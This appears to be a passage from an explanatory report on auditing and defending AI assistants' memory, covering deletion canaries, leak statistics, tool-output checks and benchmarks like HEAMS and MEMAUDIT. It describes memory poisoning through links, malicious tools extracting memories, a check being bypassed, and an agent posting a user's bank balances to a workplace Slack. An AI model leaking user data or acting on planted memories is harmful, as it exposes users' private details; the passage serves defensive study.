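Banking apps often ask for a fingerprint before a payment even when the phone is already unlocked. An assistant could do the same before it shows or uses memories about health, money or relationships. This would help a woman whose husband picks up her unlocked phone, or a couple who share one account on the family tablet. There appear to be no published tests of this defence for assistants' memory.

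A lock on sensitive memories is reliable only if the software withholds them from the model until the user passes a check. Instructing the model not to mention them would be weaker. Phones often accept the passcode when a fingerprint fails, so a husband who knows the passcode could still get in unless the assistant requires a separate secret. After the user passes the check, a malicious web page can try to extract the memories, as it could without the lock.

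Requiring a fingerprint to unlock sensitive files is harder when an agent works while the user is asleep. Muse has instructions to update its files every hour, including overnight, when the user can't provide a fingerprint. Its sensitive files would either have to stay locked until morning and go out of date, or stay unlocked all night.

### Checking what goes to tools

An assistant can send private information to the wrong place even without a malicious tool. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from the Canadian AI research institute Mila, describes a technology executive who asked his agent to review his bank accounts each month. The agent posted his balances and biggest expenses to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. A check that blocked only suspicious destinations would probably have allowed the post, because the Slack account belonged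 to his own company.

A better check compares the content of each message with the task. The strictest version lists the details each tool may receive. A restaurant service, for instance, might get a time, the number of guests and any dietary needs, but no other health information. This makes the assistant somewhat less flexible, and it can fail when a tool accepts free text, because the assistant can put anything there. A second model could read the free text first, but it would need the same kind of judgement that models lacked in CIMemories.

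Gao and colleagues found that two defences reduced but did not stop extraction by a malicious tool. NebuSec got memories past Sentinel, Muse's check on outgoing data. Neither kind of check can do much to stop a dishonest tool that asks for information it could plausibly need, such as a medical booking service that asks about medication.

### Copies and consequences

The deletion method with the best test results tracks what the assistant made from each memory, though it can't remove facts that other records support independently. An audit has to check each kind of copy separately. *Deployment time memorization foundation model agents* proposes a "Forgetting Residue Score" that measures leakage after deletion for each layer of memory. The paper compares five levels of deletion, the first of which deletes nothing and serves as a baseline for leakage.

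Separate scores for each kind of copy show where deletion fails. Suppose auditors test original messages, summaries, embeddings and caches equally often, and recover a deleted diagnosis from 60% of the summaries but from none of the other copies. The average recovery rate is 15%, which a reader could mistake for a small problem across the whole system, although all the failures are in the summaries.

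The same paper varies how heavily the system summarises and how many memories it retrieves. It compares how well the agent remembers things for its user with how much an attacker can extract. If a provider reports both measures, it can't present a loss of memory as a gain in privacy.

Deleting a false memory doesn't undo what the assistant did because of it. If a planted note led an agent to order from the wrong supplier, somebody still has to find the order and cancel it. Ding and colleagues therefore want outside commitments to remain traceable to the memory that authorised them. They also warn that rollback creates a new opening for attackers. An attacker who could trigger it might, for example, restore a memory the user had deleted.

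### What MITRE and OWASP list

Security teams often plan their defences around public lists of threats. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, has an entry for memory poisoning, AML.T0080. Microsoft uses ATLAS and a related MITRE catalogue to describe the marketing links in three stages: the user clicks a link, a prompt injection reaches the assistant, and a planted memory gives the company behind the link lasting influence. The catalogue's term for this last stage is "persistence", which security specialists also use for malware that survives a restart.

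OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, includes memory and context poisoning among its top ten risks for AI agents.

These entries give companies a common name for an attack and a reason to plan for it, but they don't measure how well any defence works. A company that prepared only for memory poisoning would miss failures that need no attacker, such as an assistant including a user's true diagnosis in an email to the user's manager.

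### Canaries and control accounts

An auditor can test deletion by giving an assistant a canary, which is an invented detail, then deleting it and checking whether it comes back. Jarin and colleagues had to invent their own test data, partly because public collections of conversations usually have personal details removed. A good canary is plausible enough for the assistant to save but too rare for it to guess. For example, if the canary were a village name chosen at random from 10,000 invented names, an assistant picking at random from the same list would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

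In practice, assistants don't guess at random, so the auditor also needs accounts that never held the canary. A third group, in which the canary stays in memory, shows whether the questions can detect it at all. The test then works like this:

1. The auditor opens many similar accounts and assigns each one at random to a group.
2. The "kept" and "deleted" groups receive the canary in an ordinary conversation. The control group has the same conversation without it.
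3. The auditor deletes the canary from the "deleted" group, following the provider's instructions.
4. After the provider's time limit has passed, the auditor asks every account the same questions.
5. Someone who doesn't know which group an account belongs to scores the answers.

If *k*, *d* and *c* are the shares of kept, deleted and control accounts that reveal the canary, the share of the detectable memory that remains after deletion is

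(*d* − *c*) ÷ (*k* − *c*)

If the canary comes back in 60% of kept accounts, 20% of deleted ones and 4% of controls, subtracting the control rate from the other two gives 16 ÷ 56, or about 29%. With 100 accounts in each group, the 16-point difference between deleted and control accounts has a margin of error of about 9 points. Deletion has clearly failed for some accounts, but the auditor can't say precisely how many.

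Without the "kept" group, an assistant that never saved the canary would appear to have deleted it completely. Asking the assistant about the canary in the "deleted" accounts before the deletion would also reveal whether it had been saved, but the question itself might create a new memory, as it may have done in the audit by Jarin and colleagues.

Control accounts can also reveal leaks between users. If a control account produces the exact village name from another account, a leak is the most likely explanation.

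### What 300 clean answers prove

An auditor who finds no leaks still can't conclude that the leak rate is zero. The calculation is the same as for attacks that fail every time: 300 clean results from independent probes still allow a true rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. For *n* probes, the exact limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For several values of *n*, the table gives this limit and the chance that a product with a true leak rate of 1% would pass.

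| Independent probes, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.004% |

A single leak among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

These figures don't apply to 300 questions put to one account. If that account's deletion happened to work, all 300 answers will be clean, even if deletion fails for one user in twenty. Earlier questions can also change later answers by creating new memories or prompting the assistant to refuse.

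Statisticians use a rough correction for results that come in groups. If an auditor asks *m* questions in each account, and *r* measures how alike the answers within an account are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Take *r* as 0.5. Thirty questions in each of ten accounts are then worth about 19 independent probes, which raises the limit from 1% to about 14%. Putting all 300 questions to one account is worth about two probes, and the limit becomes 78%.

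Auditors should spread their tests over several weeks and repeat them after major updates, because testing many accounts at once can miss a fault they share. In March 2023, a change to OpenAI's servers caused a sudden rise in the cancelled requests that exposed chat titles. An auditor who had tested 300 accounts the day before the change might well have found no problem.

Auditing with independent accounts takes a lot of time. Jarin and colleagues used only two invented people per assistant, yet needed about 400 hours to collect their data, with 732 conversations for each assistant. They built software to automate the conversations, but the products had defences against automation and could change during the study. An audit with 300 separate accounts would be difficult without the provider's permission.

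### The Agent Memory System Card and HEAMS

Mila and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, have developed two tools that could make such audits easier to compare. Mila did the work and Mozilla paid for it. The Agent Memory System Card, or AMS Card, is a template in which a provider describes its memory system:

- which information about the user it keeps
- the routes by which that information gets in and out
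- which parts users can read, correct or erase
- where the provider stores everything
- the evidence behind any claims about performance

These answers are often available already, but according to the release on WebWire, providers scatter them across privacy policies, technical documents and promotional pages. A completed card for ChatGPT, for example, would have to explain its deletion controls in one place, including that deleting a chat can leave a saved memory behind. The card would still be the provider's own description, and Copilot's memory screen shows how incomplete those can be.

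*Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mozilla's hope that people will compare memory systems "the same way you compare cars". Mozilla also thinks memory should be kept with the user, who should choose what each agent may release. The card doesn't require this, so a provider that keeps everything on its own servers can also fill it in.

The second tool, Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems (HEAMS), came out in November 2026 and tests a system on performance, efficiency, privacy, user control and security. Mila combined these tests because developers mostly measure accuracy and speed, and rarely test the other qualities on the same system. Earlier experiments support testing them together. In BEMULA, for example, LangMem seemed good at forgetting, but did poorly when the researchers asked it about facts it should have kept.

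Separate scores would let a hospital and a student choose different systems. They could also show whether a defence reduces one problem but worsens another, as when a system leaks less because it remembers less. The announcement doesn't name the systems Mila tested or give their scores.

Mila invites people who build or use memory systems to test those systems with HEAMS, which is easiest for those who control the software. The project has so far covered only memory that serves one person. Mila plans to look next at memory shared by a team or organisation, where someone has to decide who may see what.

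### MEMAUDIT

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a user can be reconstructed from the memory an agent leaves behind. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics in five categories: skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences for how an assistant should help. An agent then helped each user with ordinary tasks that might bring out these characteristics without naming them. A separate model checked each task and rejected it if its wording alone revealed a hidden characteristic.

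The researchers repeated this with five memory systems. Afterwards, one model tried to fill in each characteristic from the stored memory, and another scored the answer from 0 to 1. Because the categories differ in size, the overall score *B* is the average of the five category averages:

*B* = (*B*₁ + *B*₂ + *B*₃ + *B*₄ + *B*₅) ÷ 5

The memory systems scored about 0.6 when the model could read the whole memory store, and less when it received only the five items that the system's search returned. Partly correct answers also earned points, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model recovered 60% of the characteristics exactly. Stable preferences were fairly easy to recover, while one-off experiences were harder.

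Ma and colleagues want agents to score higher, since an agent that remembers more can be more helpful, but a higher score also means a thief could learn more. The full-store result resembles what an intruder with the files would have, while the search result is closer to what someone could get by asking the assistant. A provider that judged its privacy only by the search result would underestimate the damage from a stolen backup. MEMAUDIT involves no attack, however, so its scores don't measure leak rates.

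It also reveals a weakness in how researchers measure whether defences make an assistant less useful. Agents completed nearly all the tasks even without any memory. If a provider reports that a privacy filter didn't reduce task success, the tasks may not have needed memory. A better test would include requests like the diver's for equipment that fits her camera, which an assistant can't answer properly without remembering her equipment.

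When the model couldn't recover a characteristic, the researchers checked whether the task had never invited the user to mention it, the agent hadn't raised the subject, or the simulated user had said too little. They attributed the failure to the memory system only if the conversation had contained enough evidence. Canary tests need the same check, because a canary that never properly entered the conversation can't be used to test storage or deletion.

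### What outside auditors can't see

Outside auditors can show that an assistant reveals a piece of information, but when it doesn't, they usually can't tell why. If the provider gave them access to the complete memory stores of their own test accounts, they could tell whether a planted canary had been deleted or was still stored but not revealed. MEMAUDIT makes a similar comparison between the whole store and search results. The provider wouldn't have to expose any real user's data.

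Backups, staff access and training data are harder to check. An auditor can't tell from a conversation with the assistant whether an employee has read the canary, whether a copy remains in last month's backup, or whether the provider has added it to the training data for an unreleased model. Access logs and deletion records for the test accounts would help, but the auditor would have to trust that they were complete.

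Outside tests also can't establish how often ordinary users run into a problem, because an auditor's accounts may be newer and emptier than real ones and hold different kinds of information. The provider could count suspicious saves, failed deletions and blocked messages to tools across all its users and publish the totals. It could also tell auditors when it changes the memory system, so they don't combine results from different versions.
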